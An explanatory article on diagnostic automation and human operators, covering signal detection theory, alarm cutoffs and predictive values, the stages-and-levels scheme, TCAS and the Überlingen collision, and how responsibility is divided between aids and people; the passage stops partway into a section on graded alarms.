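# Diagnostic Automation and the Human Decision-Maker: Roles, Responsibilities and Outcomes

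## What is diagnostic automation, and what does it leave to the human?

Diagnostic automation takes in data, infers the state of the world, and reports that inference to a person, who decides what to do. Examples include smoke alarms, cockpit alerts, software that marks suspicious bags at airport scanners, and image classifiers that flag possible tumours for radiologists. Most research on these devices comes from human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology concerned with people who work with machines. The field takes its mathematics from a theory that engineers developed in the 1940s for picking electronic signals out of noise.

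A factory inspection line is a simple first example. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) simulated one in a laboratory at Tel Aviv University, with 60 students acting as quality-control workers. On each trial, a rectangle on a screen represented an item from the production line. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the two ranges of length overlapped, so participants often couldn't be sure from the rectangle alone whether an item was defective. A small square above the rectangle was red if a classification system had classified the item as defective and green if it had classified it as intact. The participant then clicked "Accept" or "Reject".

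The classifier in this set-up is a *diagnostic aid*, a device or program that infers the state of the world and reports it to a person who decides. The participant is the *operator*, a term that also covers pilots, radiologists and baggage screeners.

To remove a defective item from the line, someone or something has to gather data about it, infer whether it is defective, weigh the consequences of each kind of mistake, decide, and act. The aid does only the first two. The operator weighs the consequences, decides and clicks, and also does some gathering and inferring because the rectangle is in plain view. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, similarly describes an operator who considers the aid's output in light of knowledge and experience, makes the final decision, and is responsible for the outcome. Automation that also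 selects or carries out an action belongs to later stages of the usual four-stage scheme. A smoke detector likewise leaves the response to people. *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* (Schuler and Yang) points out that when the detector rings, one person leaves the building at once and another looks for smoke or fire before deciding.

Weighing the consequences of mistakes is less clearly divided between the aid and the operator than the other tasks are. A light with two colours cannot show how strong the evidence was. Whoever chose how much evidence turns it red also took a position on whether false alarms or misses matter more.

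### Hits, misses and the cutoff

*Signal detection theory* makes that position explicit. In this theory, *signal* means that the condition sought, here a defect, is present, and *noise* means that it is absent. Two states and two possible answers give four outcomes. A red light is a hit if the item is defective and a false alarm if it is intact. A green light is a miss if the item is defective and a correct rejection if it is intact.

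Mistakes happen because the evidence is ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 25 could come from either, and no rule based on pressure alone can get every such case right. The best a person or device can do is choose a *cutoff*, say 30, and report glaucoma whenever the reading reaches it.

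Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 items, 400 of them defective, the same share as in Douer and Meyer's experiment. The scores of intact items form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of defective items form a curve of the same shape centred on 1. The classifier's *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. Here d′ is 1, so the curves overlap a good deal. We can compare the results at three cutoffs.

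| Cutoff | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lenient) | 337 | 63 | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| 0.5 (midway) | 277 | 123 | 185 | 415 | 1 |
| 1 (strict) | 200 | 200 | 95 | 505 | 1 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0 catches 60 more defective items and throws suspicion on 115 more intact ones. Raising it to 1 spares 90 intact items and lets 77 more defects through. The classifier has become no better or worse at telling the items apart, and the standard formula confirms this:

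d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. At the midway cutoff the hit rate is 69% and the false-alarm rate 31%, so d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. At the lenient cutoff the rates are 84% and 50%, and d′ is 1 − 0, again 1.

Reducing misses and false alarms together requires better evidence, meaning a larger d′. Douer and Meyer's participants also worked with a classifier whose d′ was 2.3, which caught 87% of defects and raised false alarms on 13% of intact items. Over the same 1,000 items, that comes to about 50 misses and 75 false alarms.

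The same trade-off appears in medicine. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who recommends further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers, but also recommends them for 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises these figures to 95 and 50, while d′ hardly changes (from about 1.7 to about 1.6). The radiologist therefore detects 15 more of every 100 cancers by putting 30 more of every 100 women without cancer through worry and further examinations.

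Whether such an exchange is worth making depends on how common the condition is and on what each outcome is worth. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out the rule for the best cutoff. It uses the ratio β, which gives how many times likelier the evidence at the cutoff is if the signal is present than if it is absent. If p is the share of cases with a signal and V the value of an outcome, then

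best β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(V of correct rejection − V of false alarm) / (V of hit − V of miss)]

In Douer and Meyer's factory, a correct answer earned one point, rejecting an intact item lost one, and accepting a defective item lost two. With 40% of items defective, the rule gives a β of 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. Defective items are less common than intact ones, which favors a strict cutoff, but misses lose more points, which favors a lenient one, and here the two effects cancel. A β of 1 lies where the curves cross, at the midway cutoff. Under this scoring, that cutoff earns about 260 points per 1,000 items, and each of the others earns about 210. The strict cutoff makes the fewest mistakes (295, against 308 at the midway cutoff), but it scores lower because too many of them are misses.

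Setting a cutoff requires judging how serious each kind of error would be. With a red-or-green light, the designer has made that judgement before the operator sees anything. The operator can reconsider it, but can't see the score that determined the colour.

### Why keep a person in the arrangement?

A factory with a good enough classifier could let it reject items without a human inspector. Part of the usual case for keeping the inspector is that a person who looks at the item gets their own information. If that information doesn't fully overlap with the classifier's, the two together can do better than either alone. For example, the inspector may notice a scratch outside the camera's field of view. An inspector who gets all their information through the system has nothing to add, and Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*,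 ask what responsibility a person in that position could have.

People also know things about the setting that the designer could not put into the program. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, make this argument about operational research, a field whose programs typically recommend delivery routes or schedules. Their subject is recommendation more than diagnosis, but the argument applies to both. A designer has to write general rules in advance, and circumstances can later change in ways the input data do not reflect. For example, a new supplier's steel might shine differently under the inspection lamp. Someone who has handled the problem many times knows the borderline cases and exceptions, often without being able to state them as rules. Bellenguez and colleagues call this *practical wisdom*, a term they borrow from Aristotle.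 Their argument is plausible and gives a reason to expect that operators will sometimes be right to depart from an aid, but it concerns the nature of expertise and includes no measurements of how often they are right when they do.

Deciding what a program should optimise involves values. Bellenguez and colleagues use a delivery round as their running example. A person who plans it by hand tries to keep the distance short but cannot search every possibility, and the remaining slack gives the driver some room to adapt. An efficient program removes that slack. Choosing to minimise distance can therefore make the driver's day worse, even if nobody intended it. Setting the cutoff in diagnosis involves the same kind of choice, and an operator who can see whom a false alarm or a miss will hurt can object.

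People also want someone to answer for the decision. For Bellenguez and colleagues, being responsible means having to justify a decision, amend it or bear its consequences. They argue that an algorithm can do none of these because it is not autonomous or conscious in the philosophical sense. Even if that is true, the responsible person may not have to be the one using the tool, and could instead be a designer or employer. Bellenguez and colleagues divide responsibility between the *analyst*, who builds the tool, and the decision-maker, who uses it. They warn that this division leaves gaps, because each may believe that the other is responsible for an awkward case.

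### Bainbridge's ironies

Some reasons for keeping people are more mundane. An operation may cost more to automate than the product justifies, or the public may not accept a dangerous system with no human in it. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mentions both reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper that became one of the most cited in human factors. Her main concern was how automation changes the job of the person who stays.

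Bainbridge wrote about automation that runs a process while a human stands by, mainly in process plants but with some examples from the flight deck. The designer may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but cannot automate everything. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", perhaps without any planned support. Mostly, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

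Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas someone out of practice makes it swing above and below the target. Operators also tend to be needed when something has already gone wrong, so one who is out of practice faces a harder task than a practised operator used to face every day. Someone called in to handle a sudden fault also has no time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this.

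Citing laboratory work on vigilance from 1950, Bainbridge also says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concludes that a diagnostic aid, the automatic alarm, has to do the basic monitoring, but she then asks who will notice when the alarm system itself stops working properly. Operators will not closely watch an alarm that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A plant cannot give the monitoring to unskilled staff either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that they would not know what to look for.

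Bainbridge thought another difficulty more serious. Owners install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. If the computer uses more data than a person can, and does so faster, no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

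Her evidence was thin by later standards, consisting of a handful of studies and observations from industry, and she did not measure how fast skills decay. The argument also fits a diagnostic aid less closely than it fits a self-running plant, because the inspector still sees every item and makes every decision, and so gets practice that the plant operator does not. But an inspector who relies on the colour of the light instead of examining the items gets no more practice than the plant operator, and the inspector's skill matters most for the items that the classifier gets wrong.

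### What "responsible" can mean

When Schuler writes that the operator is responsible for the outcome, "responsible" could mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these meanings with the story of a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, meaning that he had a duty to protect them. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it.

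*Role responsibility* consists of the duties that an employer, a profession or the law assigns to a person, and for which that person must answer. *Causal responsibility* is what the person's own contribution changed in the outcome. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether the person deserves blame or praise, and usually turns on what they knew and could have done. *Legal liability* is the obligation in law to pay compensation or undergo punishment for harm. (Hart also listed capacity, the ability to understand and control one's own conduct, which blame normally presupposes.)

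For the sea captain these seem to agree, but for an operator with a diagnostic aid they may not. Suppose the factory makes brake discs, and its rules make the inspector answerable for every disc that leaves the building. One disc has an internal crack, but the classifier, which works from an ultrasound scan, misses it and shows green. The inspector examines the disc as the procedure requires, sees nothing because the crack isn't visible from outside, and accepts the disc. Later the disc breaks and a driver is hurt.

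The inspector clearly has role responsibility but almost no causal responsibility, since the same disc would have shipped if the light had controlled the conveyor directly, without an inspector. It is also hard to find moral fault in what the inspector did. A court might still hold the inspector or the employer liable, depending on the applicable law. If the light had been red and the inspector had passed the disc because the shift was ending, the inspector would have had role, causal and moral responsibility.

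Douer and Meyer describe several ways a person's duties can exceed their influence. An organisation may assign someone a task without the authority to carry it out. The automation may be so opaque that formal authority is of little use. Or the operator may be free to override anything but, because of the probabilities involved, hardly ever change a result. In each case, they write, others may hold the operator fully liable in law for an outcome the operator could barely affect. They add that designers often keep a human in the system to handle unexpected events, even when the human may be unable to do so. That person may become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and legal liability when the system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

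## How does a diagnosis differ from a recommended or executed action?

In the factory, a classifier infers and an inspector decides, but a task can be divided in many other ways. Researchers usually describe these divisions with a scheme from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

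The scheme has four stages. *Information acquisition* means gathering and filtering data, as a scanner does when it produces an image of a bag. *Information analysis* means working out what the data show, and its output is a diagnosis. In Douer and Meyer's precise version of this stage, the person and the machine each assign a probability to every possible state of the world, based on what each can observe. *Action selection* means choosing what to do, and *action implementation* means doing it.

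| Device | Gathers data | Infers the state | Chooses the action | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage scanner without software | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Smoke alarm | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Tumour classifier | Machine | Machine and person | Person | Person |
| Program that advises on treatment | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, person decides | Person |
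| Automatic emergency braking | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

A car's collision warning and its automatic brakes can use the same radar and the same inference, and differ only in the last two columns.

Each stage can also be automated to different levels. Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale for action selection in 1978. Near the bottom, the machine lists the options. Further up, it narrows them down, recommends one, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. At the top, it acts without consulting anyone. The level at one stage largely doesn't determine the level at the others. For example, a hospital could let a program make the whole diagnosis and have a doctor choose the treatment unaided, or do the reverse.

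### What a recommendation adds

Suppose a classifier assigns a 30% probability that a kitchen tap is defective, and the factory can ship the tap, scrap it or retest it. Suppose also that shipping a defective tap costs 100 euros, scrapping a sound one costs 10, and a retest costs 5 and always shows whether the tap is defective.

| Action | Cost if defective | Cost if sound | Expected cost at 30% |
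|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Scrap | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Retest | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Retesting is the cheapest choice, but if the test bench is out of order, scrapping the tap is cheapest. If the tap is going to a showroom where no water will run through it, a defect might cost only 10 euros, so shipping it has an expected cost of 3 euros. In all three cases the diagnosis is the same 30% probability that the tap is defective.

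In general, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = sum over all states of [P(state | evidence) × cost of the action in that state]

A diagnosis gives the probability of each state. A recommendation also needs a list of the available actions and a cost for each combination of action and state. A program can therefore make a correct diagnosis and still give bad advice, for example because it has no record that the test bench has broken down. It can also give good advice from a poor diagnosis. With the costs in the table, retesting is best for any probability between 5% and 50%, so a program that reported 30% when the evidence supported 10% would still be right to recommend retesting.

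A diagnosis can also contain a judgement about costs, as the cutoff between a red and a green light does. But an inspector who sees a red light can still consider a retest, or remember that the tap is meant for a showroom. If the light means "scrap" instead, the program behind it either already accounts for those possibilities or, more likely, leaves them out.

### When only one response makes sense

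The difference seems to vanish when there are only two states and two actions. If a classifier uses the best cutoff for choosing between accepting and rejecting items, its red light comes on for exactly the items the inspector should reject, given the classifier's evidence. If the factory changed the light's label from "defective" to "reject", an inspector who always followed the light would treat every item as before. Likewise, most people in an office building would respond to an alarm labelled "fire" as they would to one labelled "leave".

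People who believe a fire alarm can still respond to it differently. An intensive care nurse may move patients behind the nearest fire doors because taking them down the stairs could kill them. A cook may put a lid on the burning pan, and a firefighter goes into the building. Each accepts that there is a fire but has a good reason not to leave at once. This suggests a workable test for borderline cases, which is that an output is a diagnosis if someone could accept it as true and still reasonably choose among several responses. Some outputs barely pass, such as a warning of an obstacle two seconds ahead when there is traffic on both sides and the driver can only brake.

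Even then, it matters whether the operator receives a diagnosis or a recommended action. Someone who has just burnt the toast and is told there is a fire can see that the toast may have caused the warning. If they are only told to leave, the reason could be smoke, a gas leak or a bomb threat, and the toast would explain only the smoke.

An organisation's rules can also remove the choice. If a bank refuses every applicant whose score falls below a cutoff, the scoring program selects the action in practice, even though it reports only a probability of default. European data-protection law can treat such a score as an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it. So a device's place in the four-stage scheme depends partly on the rules its users work under.

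### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners gives pilots a diagnosis first and a command later, if the danger grows. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, closing speed and altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before the two aircraft meet or pass. Two aircraft 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots (15 nautical miles a minute) have 48 seconds.

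At high cruising altitudes, that is about when TCAS issues a *traffic advisory*. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and the symbol for the other aircraft turns amber. The advisory is a diagnosis. The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but they are not supposed to manoeuvre based on the advisory alone.

If the danger persists until about 35 seconds before the closest approach, the system issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "Climb, climb", and shows a target rate of climb on the instruments. The pilot should respond within about five seconds and follow the command even if air traffic control has instructed otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The crew tells the controller, who then stops directing that aircraft's manoeuvres until the conflict is over. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself, which extends the automation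 to the fourth stage.

Pilots could in principle receive only the traffic advisory and choose their own manoeuvre, but the right choice depends on what the other crew does. Two crews who both know there is traffic ahead at their altitude may both decide to descend. The TCAS units on the two aircraft therefore exchange messages and select opposite manoeuvres. Neither crew could work out which of the two manoeuvres to make from a diagnosis alone, however accurate.

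A coordinated TCAS manoeuvre works only if both crews follow it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would normally have warned him of the conflict. Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the aircraft collided. Seven seconds later, the controller, who had just noticed the danger, told the Tupolev crew to descend. After another seven seconds, TCAS commanded the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend.

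One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS had commanded a climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. They reported this by radio shortly before the impact, but the controller did not register the report. The collision killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft.

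In their 2004 report, the German accident investigators identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the TCAS command. They also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional one. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since stated explicitly that the TCAS resolution advisory takes priority over the controller's instructions.

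Conflicting commands are harder for an operator to resolve than conflicting diagnoses. If one instrument indicates traffic and another doesn't, a pilot can consider how reliable each is, look out of the window, and settle on a probability in between. A pilot can't usefully compromise between "climb" and "descend". The Tupolev's crew would have had to compare the reasons for the two commands, but neither command came with reasons. The controller's instruction took no account of the command TCAS was about to give the Boeing, and the Tupolev's crew could not have learned this from the word "descend".

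### When the aid is wrong

TCAS shows why a designer might prefer a command, but experiments on aids that make mistakes give a reason for caution. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared diagnostic aids with aids that command an action in simulated flights through icing conditions. Ice on the wings or the tailplane can make a pilot lose control of the aircraft, but the two call for nearly opposite recoveries. With wing ice, the pilot should generally lower the nose and add power. With tailplane ice, raising the nose and reducing the flaps may save the aircraft.

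Twenty-seven pilots took part, in three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a *status display*, which showed the icing condition, and the third had a *command display*, which showed instructions for responding to it. Each pilot flew 20 approaches. Sarter and Schroeder varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

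Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. However, wrong diagnoses from the status display also harmed performance.

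A likely explanation is that a pilot who reads "tailplane ice" still has to think about what tailplane ice does to an aircraft, and may notice that the controls don't feel that way. The command "raise the nose" lets the pilot skip that step. But a display that gives only a command also leaves out the diagnosis, so missing information may explain part of the difference. Testing a display that shows both would separate the two explanations.

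How reliable a command display has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that, compared with a status display, it does an amount g of extra good when it is right and an amount l of extra harm when it is wrong. If it is right in a share r of cases, it is better on average when r × g exceeds (1 − r) × l, or when r exceeds l / (g + l). If l is nine times g, the command has to be right more than 90% of the time. In a mid-air conflict g is large, because there is little time and the two crews have no other way to coordinate. A pilot with a few minutes to identify the ice gains much less from a command.

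*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports an experiment in which eighteen participants had to match friendly units with enemy targets under time pressure. The "information automation" listed the possible pairings and the data about them. The "decision automation" came in three forms, ranging from a ranked list to a single recommended pairing. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another.

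Reliable automation of either kind made decisions faster. When the 80% aid was wrong, participants' accuracy suffered more with all three forms of decision automation than with information automation. When the 60% aid was wrong, performance suffered with both kinds. Information automation had an advantage only with the 80% aid, plausibly because a good record gives people more reason to accept an aid's output without checking, which makes automation bias more likely. A designer can't assume that reporting information instead of decisions will make up for a poor aid.

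### Eighteen experiments and a nuclear control room

A 2014 meta-analysis combined these two experiments with 16 others. Each compared at least two *degrees of automation*, a measure that rises when automation covers later stages or reaches higher levels within a stage. Many of the original papers had not reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, counted any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau correlation.

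Tau is +1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In an experiment with three degrees of automation, tau is +1 if performance improves significantly at each step, because all three pairs of conditions are in the expected order. If performance is significantly better only at the highest degree and the other two tie, two of the three pairs are in order, and the formula's correction for ties gives 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Tau would be the same whether the highest degree was slightly or much better.

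When the automation worked, performance tended to rise with the degree of automation. The average tau was 0.51 across 16 experiments, although performance fell in one of them, which involved routing unmanned aircraft. When the automation failed and people had to take over, those who had worked with a higher degree of automation tended to do worse (tau = −0.34 across nine experiments). Researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

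The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that crossed the line between analysing information and selecting actions, with average correlations of 0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. The paper suggests that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, so they can take over more easily. If this is right, automation can go quite far in diagnosis with modest drawbacks, and the serious risk begins when a machine also chooses what to do.

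The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the six experiments did not measure performance after a breakdown, and the average matches the results of just two that did, −0.82 and −1. Overlapping teams ran those two, and each team included two people who co-wrote the meta-analysis. In a breakdown, the aid also stops and the person knows it has to be replaced, whereas Sarter and Schroeder's pilots had an aid that was running but wrong. The meta-analysis counted acceptance of wrong advice separately, under loss of situation awareness, where the average correlation was −0.29 across 11 experiments. Four of those experiments showed no effect and two showed the opposite effect.

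Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the results would carry over to experts. They tested the lumberjack model with expert operators performing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room, and did not find the trade-off that the model predicts.

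In a reply titled *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, argued that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what the experiment could show. As their title indicates, they accepted that the degree of automation had no effect in this study but denied that the study refuted the model. They have a point about null results in general, since an experiment can miss a real effect if it has few participants, if the conditions differ too little, or if the failure is not one that the automation was shielding people from. But a design rule for control rooms needs evidence from control rooms, which is still missing if this experiment wasn't a proper test.

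In a related exchange with the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning objected more generally that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They think researchers should therefore build design principles from observations of complex work instead of deducing them from a general model. This would explain why a pattern from student experiments might disappear in a control room. But if complex systems are that unpredictable, Jamieson and Skraaning's own result from one nuclear simulator is also weak evidence about cockpits or hospitals.

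The evidence moderately supports giving operators a diagnosis rather than a command when the aid is sometimes wrong and the operator has time to think and can see other evidence. The most direct support comes from Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, which used trained pilots but only nine per group. The size of the difference among experienced people at work is still largely unknown.

### Do the stages hold up in practice?

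Kaber questioned how useful the scheme of stages and levels is to designers and pointed to inconsistent results in individual experiments. Part of the difficulty is that real work does not divide neatly into four steps. A pilot may start thinking about a climb before being sure that there is a threat, and then look for the traffic that would make a climb necessary. Many devices also fall between diagnosis and action. Software that ranks bags from most to least suspicious presents only an inference, but if officers open the bags in that order, the ranking also determines which passengers wait.

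Whole systems are also hard to rank by how automated they are. One hospital program might deliver a finished diagnosis, while another only lists three possible treatments for a condition the doctor has identified. The first has a high level of automation at an early stage and the second has a low level at a later stage, and the scheme gives no way to decide which is more automated overall. The meta-analysis notes this problem but avoided it because none of its 18 experiments made such a comparison, although designers often have to.

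In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns. The comparison of the six experiments had already used one simplification, merging the four stages into two, assessing the situation and acting on it. This division is coarse, but it doesn't require people to think in a fixed order, because it classifies what the machine contributes rather than how the operator thinks.

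The two-part version also works better for devices that both diagnose and select actions, provided the designer applies it to each decision separately. The ranking software provides a diagnosis of what is in a bag, and an officer can look at the image and disagree. It also selects an action when it determines whose bag to open first, and the officer may never consider a different order.

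## What does an alarm, or its absence, tell the operator?

Suppose a factory that makes brake discs buys a classifier that shows a red light for 90% of cracked discs (its hit rate) and 5% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). An inspector who sees a red light needs to know the probability that this disc is cracked, which is the alarm's *positive predictive value* and differs from both rates. The *negative predictive value* is the probability that a disc is sound when the light is green.

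Both values depend on the *base rate*, the share of discs that are cracked. If it is 1%, then 10,000 discs include 100 cracked and 9,900 sound ones. The classifier shows red for 90 of the cracked discs and 495 of the sound ones, so only 90 of the 585 red lights, or 15%, are right. It shows green for 10 cracked discs and 9,405 sound ones, so 99.9% of the green lights are right.

Bayes' rule puts this calculation in general form. If p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

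positive predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

negative predictive value = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

The table applies both formulas to the same classifier on four production lines, assuming that its hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

| Discs that are cracked | Red lights per 10,000 discs | Red lights that are right | Green lights that are right | All lights that are right |
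|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 67% | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 585 | 15% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% | 99.99% | 95% |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, about 5% of alarms are false in the first row and 98% in the last, so the rate should not be read as the share of alarms that are false. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), note that well over half the alarms may be false in some real systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts.

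An alarm that is usually wrong can still be informative. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a disc is cracked start at 1 to 99. A red light is 18 times as common among cracked discs as among sound ones (90% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, a chance of about 1 in 6.5. A green light is 9.5 times as common among sound discs as among cracked ones, so it lowers the chance of a crack to about 1 in 940. The 99.9% figure for green lights largely reflects the base rate, because 99% of the discs were sound to begin with.

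### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

Whether to reject a disc that has a 15% chance of being cracked depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. The cost of a miss is the difference in value between a hit and a miss, and the cost of a false alarm is the difference between a correct rejection and a false alarm. If P is the probability that the disc is cracked, rejecting it is worthwhile when

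P × cost of a miss > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

This holds for a disc with a red light on the 1% line if a miss is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

The same comparison gives the best cutoff, because the classifier should show red whenever its evidence makes rejection worthwhile. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a disc is cracked, given the evidence, are p / (1 − p) multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely a cracked disc is to produce that evidence than a sound one. Putting those odds into the inequality shows that the lowest likelihood ratio that justifies a red light is (1 − p) / p multiplied by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which is Meyer and Kuchar's rule for the best β.

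We can also use the rule in reverse, to find how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for an existing cutoff to be the best one. If the scores of cracked and sound discs form bell curves of equal width, the factory's classifier has a d′ of 2.9 and its cutoff has a β of 1.7. That cutoff is best if a miss is 58 times as bad as a false alarm on the 1% line, but only 0.6 times as bad on the 50% line.

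A classifier can imply either view without anyone having held it. An engineer might tune it on a test collection in which half the discs are cracked, and the factory might then install it on the line where 1% are. The software would be the same, but its settings would now imply that a miss is about 100 times worse, relative to a false alarm, than they implied in the test.

Suppose the inspector on that line thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. The best cutoff for those values is stricter than the current one. Over 100,000 discs, it would let through 180 cracked discs instead of 100, but it would cut false alarms from 4,950 to about 2,200. The inspector would prefer the stricter cutoff, since 80 extra misses are only as bad as 1,600 false alarms, and it avoids about 2,750. But an inspector who sees only the light can't tell which red lights a stricter cutoff would have turned green,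 so the only choice is to act on every red light or none. Acting on every one is better, because there are 5.5 false alarms for each cracked disc caught, and the inspector would accept up to 20.

An inspector who thinks a miss is as bad as four false alarms should ignore every red light, and so gets no benefit from the classifier. One who thinks a miss is as bad as anywhere between 5.5 and 940 false alarms should follow the light, whatever its colour. Inspectors who weigh misses very differently therefore make the same decisions, at a cutoff most of them would not have chosen.

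Designers tend to set low cutoffs for alarms. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, connect this with the fail-safe approach in engineering and point out that where safety is at stake, missing a critical event usually does more harm than a false alarm. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) add a more self-interested reason, doubting that developers will build a miss-prone alarm if they could be held responsible for the events it misses. The operator has to deal with the resulting false alarms and may start to respond late or not at all.

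### Why "93% reliable" is not enough

Researchers often describe an aid with a single figure. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), for example, describes its aid as "93% reliable". If this means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, the factory's classifier nearly matches it on the 50% line, with 92.5%. On the 0.1% line, the classifier's accuracy is higher, at 95%, but almost all its alarms are false, and a lamp that always stayed green would be 99.9% accurate.

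Two equally accurate aids can differ in which cues deserve more doubt, even at the same base rate. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had students search blurred images for the digit 3, which appeared in half of them. One group's aid was right in 90% of its red cues and 75% of its green ones, and another group's aid had the reverse figures. Both aids had a d′ of 1.93 and were right about 81% of the time overall. Users had more reason to doubt the first aid's green cues and the second aid's red ones.

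Onnasch and colleagues define "reliability" as the percentage of critical events that the alarm system detects, not as overall accuracy. Their most reliable system detected 93.75% of critical events and raised no false alarms, so every alarm was correct, but a silence could mean a missed event. An aid with 93% overall accuracy, based on a 93% hit rate and a 7% false-alarm rate, would be right in only 12% of its alarms at a base rate of 1%. To know how to treat an alarm or a silence, an operator needs the positive and negative predictive values, calculated for the base rate at that workplace.

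### Graded alarms

A predictive value is an average over quite different cases. On the 1% line, 15% of discs with a red light are cracked, but the chance is only 1.7% for a disc whose score just reaches the cutoff. A *graded alarm*, or likelihood alarm, uses two or more cutoffs to separate weak evidence from strong.

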